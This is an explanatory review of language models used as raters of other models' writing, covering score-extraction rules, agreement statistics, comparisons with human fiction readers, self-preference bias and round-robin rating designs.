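# Language models as raters of one another's writing: agreement, bias and the effect of explaining before scoring

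## How a language model rates a text and how ratings are checked

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using a large language model to score or compare texts, most often texts written by another language model. The model that does the scoring or comparing is the rater (many papers say "judge"), and the model or person that wrote the text is its generator. Researchers use raters to compare new systems, leaderboard operators use them to rank models, and developers use the scores to train models to produce more of what the rater scores highly. Raters are appealing mostly because they cost less than human readers. They are also faster, and can score thousands of texts overnight.

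Researchers can check a language model's marking of arithmetic against the right answers, but they have no answer key for short stories, so they need experiments to find out how far to trust the model's scores. This section explains how a model produces a single rating and which statistics researchers use to judge whether it is any good.

### From prompt to score

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as combining the text x with a context C, passing both to the model, and taking its output as the evaluation. Most of the work goes into writing C, the prompt. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with all the usual parts. The prompt first states the task, which is to rate a summary of a news article. It then gives the rubric, the written criteria that the rater must apply, which here is a definition of coherence on a scale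 of 1 to 5. A short list of steps follows, which the model itself wrote beforehand from the task and the rubric. The prompt ends with the article, the summary, and a form with a blank after the label "Coherence:".

Rubrics commonly use scales from 1 to 3, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. The rubric in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) is longer, with five criteria, a scale from 0 to 100, and a score anchor for each band of about twenty points.

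The rating is whatever the model writes in the blank. A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which at the blank includes the permitted scores. The researcher needs a rule for turning the probabilities into a single number, and the choice of rule matters more than one might expect.

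Suppose a rater works on a scale of 1 to 10 and, for some story, gives probability 0.6 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 9. One rule takes the most likely score, which is 7. Another takes the expected score, the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities:

0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.2 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 7.5

For a second story, the rater assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 6 and 0.1 to 5. The most likely score is again 7, so the two stories tie under the first rule. But the second story's expected score is 6.5, one point lower than the first's.

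Liu and colleagues adopted the expected score because they had noticed that models often give one score much more than the others, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, later compared the expected score with the most likely score on pairs of answers where the preferred one was known. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B scored each answer alone, the most likely score produced a tie on 35 percent of the pairs in one benchmark, and switching to the expected score raised accuracy from 72.2 to 79.3 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-4o the gain was smaller, from 84.0 to 88.0 percent.

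A third rule is to draw the score at random according to the model's probabilities, as chatbots normally do with words. The same text can then get a different score each time it is rated. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve raters score the same responses ten times each. Even the most consistent raters gave their own most frequent score only 70 to 80 percent of the time. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, one large Llama model scored the preferred response higher in 50.1 percent of pairs and gave both responses the same score in about 42.5 percent.

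The expected score therefore looks like the better choice, but it is often unavailable. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities in 2023, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores for each summary and used their frequencies to estimate the probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that newer closed models increasingly restrict access to token probabilities, and that several model families block it entirely on their latest release. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Studies that use the strongest current models as raters therefore mostly have to use written scores or averages over repeated runs.

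Reading scores directly from the model's probabilities can mislead, because the software usually uses only the permitted scores and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. This produces a rating even when the model was about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked G-Eval's prompt on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and found that the five permitted scores together held about 0.001 percent of the probability. The prompt ends with a colon, and the model was about to write a space. Putting a space before each score raised the share to 99 percent, but all five options then began with the same token, and every summary received the same score. A table of results would not reveal such a formatting defect. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a study of how to combine several raters' scores, recommends that every report state the score range, the rule for extracting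 the score, and whether expected scores came from token probabilities or written labels.

### One text at a time, or two together

The ratings described so far are pointwise, meaning that the rater scores one text alone. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two texts together and picks the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the two methods. Ten stories make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Researchers usually run each pair twice with the order swapped, because raters often favour one position. Pointwise rating needs fewer runs, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the rater changes.

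Some pairwise prompts force a choice, while others allow a tie, or even two kinds of tie ("both good" and "both bad"). Models may rarely use the option. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open models pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well, so that a tie was the right verdict. In pointwise scoring, the models gave both responses the same score in 85 to 93 percent of the pairs, but in pairwise comparison they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent.

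Tripathi and colleagues then tried to mislead the raters. They rewrote the response that a rater had judged worse in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, and asked for a new verdict. About 35 percent of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with about 9 percent of pointwise ones. Putting two texts side by side seems to magnify any difference between them, whether or not it is relevant. This can help when the difference is relevant. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o was right more often when it compared two answers (90.5 percent) than when it scored them separately (88.0 percent), though several smaller models did better with separate scores.

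Style is hard to separate from quality in fiction. An assertive tone is irrelevant to whether a response used bullet points as instructed, but tone is part of what a reader judges in a story, and no one has a clear way to decide which differences of style should count.

### Why creative writing is the hard case

Before model raters, the standard automatic measures were BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. They are tolerable for translation, but two good stories written from the same prompt may share almost no phrases, and Gu and colleagues single out story generation as a task where such measures do badly. Zheng and colleagues had the same difficulty with general chat, because most of their questions had no reference answer and they doubted they could write rules to grade the replies.

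The other difficulty is that readers disagree. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, and equals 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators checked answers against a reference, and alpha was 0.79. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which people compared news summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5, and alpha was 0.07. Neither task involved fiction, but rating a short story is surely closer to the second, where people had no reference and little more than their own taste to go on.

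When a rater and a reader disagree about whether an answer is correct, one of them has usually made a mistake. A disagreement about creative writing may only reflect a difference in taste, so one reader's verdict cannot show whether the rater is wrong. Researchers need to use several readers per text and report how well those readers agreed with each other.

### Reliability and validity

Ratings can fail on reliability, which is how consistent they are across runs, prompts and raters, or on validity, which is how well they measure the intended quality. For writing, the measure of quality is usually what human readers think of it. A rater that gives every story a 7 is perfectly reliable, but you can't use its ratings to tell which stories are better. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) take the distinction between reliability and validity from measurement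 theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

Reliability is easy to test because it needs no human readers, and recent raters often do well. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an alpha across repeated runs of 0.977 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.958 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had found only 0.27 to 0.56 on the same benchmark with older open models. Newer raters probably explain part of the gap, and settings may explain some of the rest. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributes between 38 and 100 percent of the variation between repeated runs to the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Setting the temperature to zero makes a rater's scores more consistent but doesn't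 make it better at judging texts.

A model that rates consistently across repeated runs can still be sensitive to the order of the answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on repeated runs, higher than either Gemini or Claude, but it changed its verdict on 19 percent of the pairs when the two answers swapped places.

Validity has to be tested separately from stability. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven raters whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording or format, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made a claim stronger or weaker, and human annotators confirmed the direction, so the verdict should have changed. The raters kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but responded to only 31.9 percent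 of the meaningful ones. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither figure limits the other, so evidence of stability cannot replace a test of whether a rater notices changes that matter. The share of meaningful edits that raters notice could be quite different for fiction, but the same reasoning applies.

The essay audit found similar results, describing its raters as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". Each rater had its own severity, a general tendency to score low or high whoever wrote the text, and severity barely changed with temperature. Averaging many runs of the same rater therefore makes the score more stable but does not correct for severity. The audit also measured accuracy against the typical gap between the two trained human markers of each essay set, and the best rater beat that benchmark on only one of four sets.

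Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Chehbouni and colleagues studied how researchers use SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores for qualities such as fluency. The original annotators judged five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies asked models to score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and gave them a new definition of fluency or none. They then correlated the models' scores with the original ones. When the correlation is low, it's hard to know whether the model misjudged the summaries or was given a different task from the annotators.

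### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters who share a habit. Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of stories and agree on 80. Suppose also that each of them picks the first story 70 percent of the time. Two raters with that habit who never read a word would both pick the first story in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the pairs and both pick the second in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they would agree on 58 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters have filled:

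kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Han and colleagues call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". Correcting for chance can lower kappa sharply. If both raters pick the first story 90 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.82, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa slightly below zero.

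Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of texts. Spearman's version replaces the scores with ranks and correlates those. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of texts that both raters order the same way, subtracts the pairs they order oppositely, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 to 1. If one rater scores three stories 6, 7 and 8 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1 because the order is identical, but raw agreement and kappa are 0 because the raters never give a story the same score.

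Both measures describe these raters accurately. A rater's severity does no harm if that rater scores every story and the aim is to rank them, but it does a lot of harm when different raters score different stories, or when someone sets a cut-off such as "keep everything above 6". Han and colleagues tested 54 models on answer checking. The scores of 36 models correlated with people's at 0.80 or better, but only 27 of those 36 also agreed with people, as measured by kappa, about as closely as people agreed with each other.

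Tied scores make it harder to compare scoring methods. When Liu and colleagues replaced the expected score with whole-number scores, Spearman's correlation with people fell slightly, from 0.514 to 0.502, while Kendall's tau rose from 0.418 to 0.446. They attributed the rise to the many ties and warned against reading it as an improvement. Because the two coefficients moved in opposite directions, a study that reports only one can make either method look better.

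### The 2023 studies and the turn to outside raters

The figure of 0.514 is the one that made G-Eval's name. It was the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores on SummEval. The best earlier automatic measure in their comparison reached 0.474, and the common form of ROUGE managed 0.165. (G-Eval asked for the score alone; other researchers tested in the same year whether having the rater explain its score brings it closer to people's.)

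Zheng and colleagues compared model ratings directly with human ones using MT-Bench, a benchmark they built with 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing and roleplay. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter on 85 percent of the pairs of answers, while two human voters agreed with each other on 81 percent. A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it sides with the majority more consistently than any one person does. The result gave developers an alternative to paying for human votes, and the use of language models as raters spread quickly.

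The 85 percent figure leaves out ties and cases in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the order changed. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66 percent of pairs, and people agreed with each other on 63 percent. Random verdicts would agree half the time under the first count and a third of the time under the second, so the kappa formula gives 0.70 for the 85 percent and 0.49 for the 66 percent. On either count, GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but the agreement is more modest than "over 80 percent" suggests. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70 percent for evenly matched models to nearly 100 percent for lopsided pairs, so agreement on comparisons of today's leading models is probably nearer the lower end. Zheng and colleagues combined creativity, accuracy and relevance into one overall preference,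 so the 85 percent doesn't measure agreement on creative writing specifically.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and that Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25 percent higher. They found no such bias in GPT-3.5 and considered their data too limited to establish self-preference, a rater's favouring of its own output beyond what the quality warrants. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones on average, even among the pairs where human judges had preferred the human summary. They worried that a model trained on such scores could reinforce its own tendencies.

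The obvious precaution was to use another company's model as the rater, so that the model under test didn't rate itself. This is easy to do, but it doesn't correct for a rater's severity or for tastes that models from different companies may share. By 2026, careful studies also divide the work among models from several developers. Chen and colleagues used three separate model families to generate, verify and rate their edited claims. Guo and colleagues used xAI's Grok 4.6 to label whether a model's output had carried out a given instruction. They then repeated the labelling with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which agreed with Grok on 1,549 and 1,532 of 1,568 outputs, respectively. Whether a model has carried out an instruction is a fairly plain question of fact, and such close agreement would be surprising for ratings of short stories.

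## Comparisons with human readers of fiction

The most direct test of a model rater is to give the same stories to people and to the model, hide who wrote them, and compare the scores. Researchers have done this with fiction since 2023. Model raters agree with people fairly well on simple questions, such as whether a story follows its prompt, but much less well on how good the story is. In several studies, model raters also strongly preferred stories written by models. It is hard to say how much of this is error, because human readers of fiction also disagree with one another, in one study almost completely.

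### Professional readers

In *Art or Artifice?*, an influential early study, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight writers and writing teachers how to measure creativity in fiction, and reduced their answers to 14 yes/no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story has a subtext. They then summarized the plots of 12 short stories from *The New Yorker* in one sentence each, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of about the same length as the original from every summary. Ten other experts, including literary agents and creative writing professors, read the 48 stories without bylines, with three experts reading each story.

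The New Yorker stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests. Claude's passed 30.0 percent, GPT-4's 27.9 percent and GPT-3.5's 8.7 percent. When the experts ranked the four stories that shared a plot, they put the New Yorker story first 89 percent of the time.

The experts often disagreed about individual tests. Their kappa averaged 0.41 and was only 0.27 on whether a story held together as a whole. They agreed more on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. Adding up 14 answers cancels some of the disagreement, but the range of stories, from a Nobel laureate's to GPT-3.5's, must also have raised the correlation.

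Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, gave ten models the same tests and checked whether they ranked the model-written stories as the experts had. Six of the ten had a negative average correlation with the experts, which means they tended to prefer the stories the experts liked less. The highest correlation was 0.25, for Claude 3 Opus. Under a new prompt that had it compare each story with the New Yorker original, Claude 3.5's correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.49, and the share of pairs it ordered correctly rose from 64 to 75 percent. But 12 plots with three model stories each give only 36 pairs, so it ordered just four more correctly. Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark that best matched the experts' rankings, which probably inflates the result.

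The New Yorker sets a very high standard, and the models in these tests are long out of date. Comparing current models with amateur writers is more relevant to how raters are used today.

### A rater that gave every model story full marks

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compares language models with human readers as raters of fiction. The researchers drew 100 human stories at random from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories from a Reddit forum. Five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) wrote 20 stories each from other prompts in the collection. A group of 115 readers, from professors to people with no academic background, rated stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written them.

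The model rater was Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had written none of the stories. It was given the same definitions as the readers and, like them, was not told who or what had written each story. It scored each dimension in a separate conversation because, in early trials, asking for all 11 scores at once made them too similar. It gave its score first and then a justification of up to 30 words.

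The average scores on six of the dimensions were:

| Dimension | People, human stories | People, model stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

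People rated the two sets of stories nearly equally. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and both favoured the models. Llama scored the model stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions. On six of them, including creativity, it gave all 100 model stories a 5.

This is a ceiling effect. A rater that gives a good story the top score cannot score a better one higher, so any difference it might have noticed goes unrecorded. These ratings cannot show whether GPT-5.2 or Mistral Large 3 writes more creatively, because each model's 20 stories average exactly 5.00, and more stories of the same kind would only produce more fives. Developers who trained a model on these scores would have the same problem, since no story scores higher than any other. The correlation with human readers is also undefined, because its formula divides by the spread of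 the rater's scores, which is zero.

The ceiling also hides how strongly Llama favoured the models' stories. On creativity, its average scores for human and model stories differ by 0.10, about the same as people's 0.11, but its scores had no room to go higher. On fluency, where Llama marked human stories down more, the gap was 0.57, compared with 0.19 for people. Because Llama is an open model, Tutone and colleagues could have computed expected scores from its token probabilities, which might have distinguished between some of the stories it gave a five.

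Llama's scores for the human-written stories varied enough to compare with people's scores story by story, using a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so Llama's surprise scores were almost unrelated to people's. Llama's creativity scores also seemed to reflect different qualities from people's. People's creativity scores correlated most strongly with their scores for qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. Llama's correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration, and not at all with its scores for surprise.

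Tutone and colleagues found that Llama preferred model-written prose in general. They call this a self-preference bias, but Llama was not rating its own work. Using an outside rater, the usual precaution against self-preference, did not prevent the bias.

The 115 readers gave 441 ratings, an average of 2.21 per story, so the human data are more limited than the number of readers suggests. About 91 percent of the readers were native speakers of Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories for anyone who preferred to read in Italian. Those who read the translations judged a person's plot in a model's prose, which may have narrowed the gap they saw. Llama was also the only model rater, and another model might use more of the scale.

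### When readers disagree with each other

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), published in November, focuses on how much readers disagree, which averages can hide. The researchers tested whether reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, produce deeper stories. They generated 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words, each pair from a single premise. Twenty pairs compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, and the other 40 compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology picked the better story in each pair on five dimensions, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall, with no ties allowed.

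To build the model rater, the researchers tried several set-ups of Llama and Qwen models on an older collection of 97 stories with human scores. For each dimension, they kept the set-up that agreed best with the human scores, and the combined rater reached a correlation of 0.64. It then scored each new story separately, and the story with the higher average score counted as its choice.

The rater chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs. Human readers gave the reasoning models' stories 55.2 percent of their overall votes and 58.0 percent of their votes on single dimensions. On the DeepSeek pairs, the readers gave R1 only 42.9 percent of their overall votes, while the rater chose it in 19 of 20. None of the readers' overall preferences was statistically significant.

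The difference between the rater and the readers is a little smaller than 98 percent against 55 percent suggests. On average, the rater scored the reasoning model's story 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. A moderate preference like this, if consistent, is enough for that model to win nearly every pair when only the higher score counts. The readers' percentage counts individual votes, so it includes all their disagreements with each other.

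Agreement between readers was close to chance. Two readers made the same overall choice on 51.9 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected from coin tosses, and Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070 over all the questions. One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80 percent of the time and another chose it 37 percent of the time.

With agreement this low, most of the pairs have no correct answer. Seven votes always produce a majority, but another seven readers could easily produce the opposite one, so a rater scored against these majorities would gain and lose marks largely by luck. For most pairs, the most accurate prediction is that readers will split. No single choice among the 59 is therefore clearly wrong, but a rater that leans the same way almost every time does not reflect how people respond to these stories.

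All seven readers agreed on three of the 60 pairs. They preferred the reasoning model's story in two and DeepSeek-V3's in the third, where one reader complained that R1's story took too long to reach the prompt. The rater chose the reasoning model in all three. The researchers take the unanimous pairs as a sign that readers converge when one story is plainly better. That may be true, but three pairs are weak evidence for it, since seven people tossing coins would be unanimous about once in 64 pairs.

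They also argue that the disagreement reflects taste rather than carelessness. The readers took their time, and for six of the seven, the overall choice closely matched their choice on one dimension. That dimension varied, with engagement mattering most to some and emotional effect to others. This is suggestive, but a reader who has already picked a favourite may choose it on every dimension. No reader saw the same story twice, so there is no way to check whether their choices reflect lasting taste or a passing mood.

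Harel-Canada and colleagues (2024) had found much better agreement in an earlier study using the same five dimensions. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, gives their alpha as 0.72. The November researchers recalculated agreement from the 2024 ratings with a different statistic, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between stories. They got 0.24 for a single reader and 0.60 for the average of five. These figures are hard to reconcile with 0.72, but they are still well above the new study's 0.08 and 0.27. The older collection mixed human stories with the work of weak models from 2023, and readers agree more easily when some of the stories are bad. The rater's correlation of 0.64 also comes from that collection. The rater had learned to tell good stories from poor ones, which was little help in choosing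 between two competent ones.

It is only partly clear what the rater was responding to. The rater gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which readers also tended to prefer, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 write sentences of almost the same length, so sentence length can't explain the rater's preference for R1. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers measured each story's perplexity, or how unexpected its wording was to one of the Llama models they used as raters, and the reasoning model's story was less familiar in all 60 pairs.

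### Experts and everyone else

If readers differ in taste, it matters which readers a study recruits. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared three groups of raters on the same material. They asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two graduate students in psychology with creative writing experience rated all 431 usable stories. A group of 96 non-experts rated 273 of them, with five ratings per story, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated the full set. The average creativity scores, out of 5, were:

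| Raters | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Model raters | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The model raters shared the general public's preference, as represented by the non-experts, but exaggerated it. Their ratings were badly wrong when measured against those of the experts.

Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for features of the stories that predicted each group's scores. Experts gave higher scores to stories whose content differed from that of other stories based on the same three words. Non-experts and model raters gave those stories lower scores and preferred stories with a wider variety of words. The researchers conclude that untrained readers see elaborate language as creative.

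Another explanation is that the experts had read more of the stories. The models often repeated themselves. The phrase "in the heart of the" appears 33 times in their stories, while no five-word phrase appears more than twice in the human ones. Someone who reads 431 stories will get tired of this, but the non-experts read only about 14 each, and a model that rates one story at a time has no other stories to compare it with. It is reasonable to enjoy a story on its own and to find it tedious after reading many like it.

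Although the authors' names were hidden, the experts guessed correctly whether a person or a model had written a story 94 percent of the time. Some of their low scores may reflect a dislike of machine writing as such. The non-experts guessed correctly 81 percent of the time and still gave the models' stories higher scores.

Model raters do not always agree with ordinary readers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the SummEval news summaries, which have separate scores from three experts and five crowdworkers. A Qwen model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not answering at random but shared some standard that neither the experts nor the model used. News summaries are very different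 from fiction, but whether the rater looked good or useless depended on which group Narayanan compared it with, so a report that a rater "agrees with humans" means little unless it describes those humans.

### The features behind the scores

Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, used the same kind of three-word story to study what different raters reward. Each of 997 stories written by people had scores from four human raters, and the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 to rate them too. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.39 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.19 for Sonnet 3.7, although the researchers had expected Sonnet, a much newer model, to be closer to people.

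Each model also wrote 1,071 stories and rated them. GPT-3.5 never gave its own stories less than 3 out of 5, though it gave many human stories a 1 or a 2. Sonnet 3.7 gave at least 85 percent of its own stories a 4 or a 5. People didn't rate the models' stories, so these scores alone can't show whether the models overrated themselves or wrote better stories than paid volunteers with a four-minute limit.

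To find out what the scores depended on, the team measured each story's length, the emotions its words express, and how closely its words connect in a network built from the grammar of its sentences. They trained a classifier to predict low, middle or high scores from these measurements and checked which ones mattered most to its predictions. For people's scores, length mattered most, followed by the network measures. GPT-3.5's scores for human stories depended on similar features, but its scores for its own stories depended more on emotional words, especially joyful and angry ones. Sonnet 3.7's scores depended on a mixture of these features for both kinds of story.

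The results for people and GPT-3.5 are plausible, but those for Sonnet 3.7 need caution. The classifier predicted Sonnet's scores for its own stories with a suspiciously high accuracy of 99.6 percent. Each story was in the data four times, once per run, and the runs gave almost identical scores. If copies of a story ended up in both the training and the test data, the classifier could have predicted its score just by recognising it. A simpler method that can't memorise stories was right 85.7 percent of the time, about what you'd get by always answering "high". The features that the classifier used for Sonnet may therefore only be those that distinguish one story from another.

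### Narrower questions and larger samples

Raters agree more when the question depends less on taste. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the researchers checked 100 stories by hand for features including completeness, genre, tone and fit with the prompt. Two people agreed on 91.6 percent of these labels, and the model rater agreed with people almost as often, on 89.9 percent. These are raw figures, so some of the agreement is due to chance.

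*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about how well a story works as a narrative, including whether its events follow logically and whether it is complete. On 200 stories, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median score of three readers. Each reader's correlation with the median of the other two averaged 0.40. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the median of three scores is less noisy than the median of two. Two smaller models that specialise in evaluation had correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

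Averaging over many stories also helps. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) had models rate 1,056 stories on six criteria. According to the narrative theory survey, the models' average scores ranked the story-writing systems much as people did, but their scores for single stories had only moderate to weak correlations with people's. A leaderboard built from hundreds of ratings can therefore be reliable even when each rating is poor. But averaging doesn't remove consistent bias or severity, so Llama's extra points for model-written stories would remain, as would the preference for reasoning models.

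### Bias, taste or noise

A rater's scores may differ from readers' scores because the rater is biased, because its scores reflect a different but defensible taste, or because the readers' scores are too noisy to match. A comparison with readers can't fully separate these explanations, but it can put bounds on the amount of noise.

Narayanan describes the calculation. If r is the reliability of one reader's scores, the average of k readers has a reliability of

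R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and even a perfect rater can't be expected to have a correlation with that average above the square root of R. Take the 2.21 readers per story that Tutone and colleagues had, and suppose each was as reliable as a reader in the 2024 psychological depth study, at 0.24. Then R is 0.41 and the limit is 0.64. If they were only as reliable as the readers in the November study, at 0.08, the limit falls to 0.40. Kendall's tau usually comes out lower than an ordinary correlation on the same data, and for bell-shaped scores these limits correspond to taus of roughly 0.44 and 0.26. So Llama's 0.23 for creativity was either about half of what anyone could have achieved or nearly all of it. Its 0.01 for surprise is poor in either case.

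However, noise is a bad explanation for one-sided gaps. Readers' random errors would raise some scores and lower others, and would mostly cancel over 100 stories. They can't explain why Llama gave full marks to every model story, or why the psychological depth rater chose the reasoning model 59 times.

The remaining possibilities are bias and taste, and which one applies depends on whose taste sets the standard. Raters that give higher scores to polished, wordy prose match the preferences of the non-experts in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues. Some high scores are hard to defend as taste, since other researchers have got them for literary-sounding nonsense, but most of the stories here were competent, and scoring them well is not a mistake. Larger collections of human preferences, such as LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench, reduce the noise but don't settle whose preferences should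 count.

These comparisons also cannot show that a rater favours a story because a model wrote it. The model stories differed from the human ones in vocabulary, sentence length and subject, and a rater might score a person's story just as highly if it shared those features. To test for favouritism, researchers need texts of equal quality that differ in who wrote them.

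## Studies in which every model rates every other

In round-robin rating, every model in a group writes something and then rates everything the group wrote, including its own work. The design is meant to show whether a model treats its own stories differently from those of other models. A comparison with human readers cannot show this, although it can show that a rater prefers model-written stories. Round-robin rating needs no human readers, so researchers can run it on thousands of texts.

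### The rating matrix

Researchers arrange the scores in a matrix with one row for each rater and one column for each generator. Suppose models A, B and C write stories with true qualities of 6, 5 and 4. A scores every story a point too high, B's scores are accurate, and C scores every story a point too low, so their severities are +1, 0 and −1. Each model also adds half a point to its own stories. The matrix is then:

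| Rater | Stories by A | Stories by B | Stories by C | Own score minus average for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 6 | 5 | +2.0 |
| B | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | −1.0 |

Each row contains one rater's scores for every generator, so a generous rater has a high row average. Each column contains every rater's scores for one generator, so a generator whose stories the group likes has a high column average. The three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right contain the self-ratings, and only they include the half-point bonus.

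The last column shows the raw gap, the simplest measure of self-preference. The bonus is the same for all three models, but the raw gap makes A look strongly biased towards itself and C biased against itself, because A's stories are better than the others and C's are worse.

An alternative compares scores down a column, setting A's score for its own stories against B's and C's scores for the same stories. This removes differences in story quality but not in how severely each model rates. In this example the column gaps are again +2.0, +0.5 and −1.0, because the best writer is also the most generous rater.

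Averaging over the whole group removes both problems. The diagonal cells average 5.5 and the other six average 5.0, a difference equal to the true bonus of 0.5. This works because each model appears once on the diagonal, as both rater and generator, so generous raters and good writers raise the two averages equally.

Researchers often estimate the bonus with a mixed-effects model, which also gives a margin of error and can cope with missing ratings. The version that Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used can be written as

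score = baseline + b × self + rater + generator + text + error

Here "self" is 1 when the rater produced the text and 0 otherwise, so b is the self-preference bonus. The rater term captures how severely each rater scores, and the generator term captures the average quality of each generator's texts. The text term is included because several ratings of one text are not independent evidence about the model that produced it. The statistical model treats these three terms as random draws from bell curves, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average when few ratings support them.

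"Quality" in such a model means only what the raters agree on. If they all overrate wordy stories, the generator term will be too high for models that write them.

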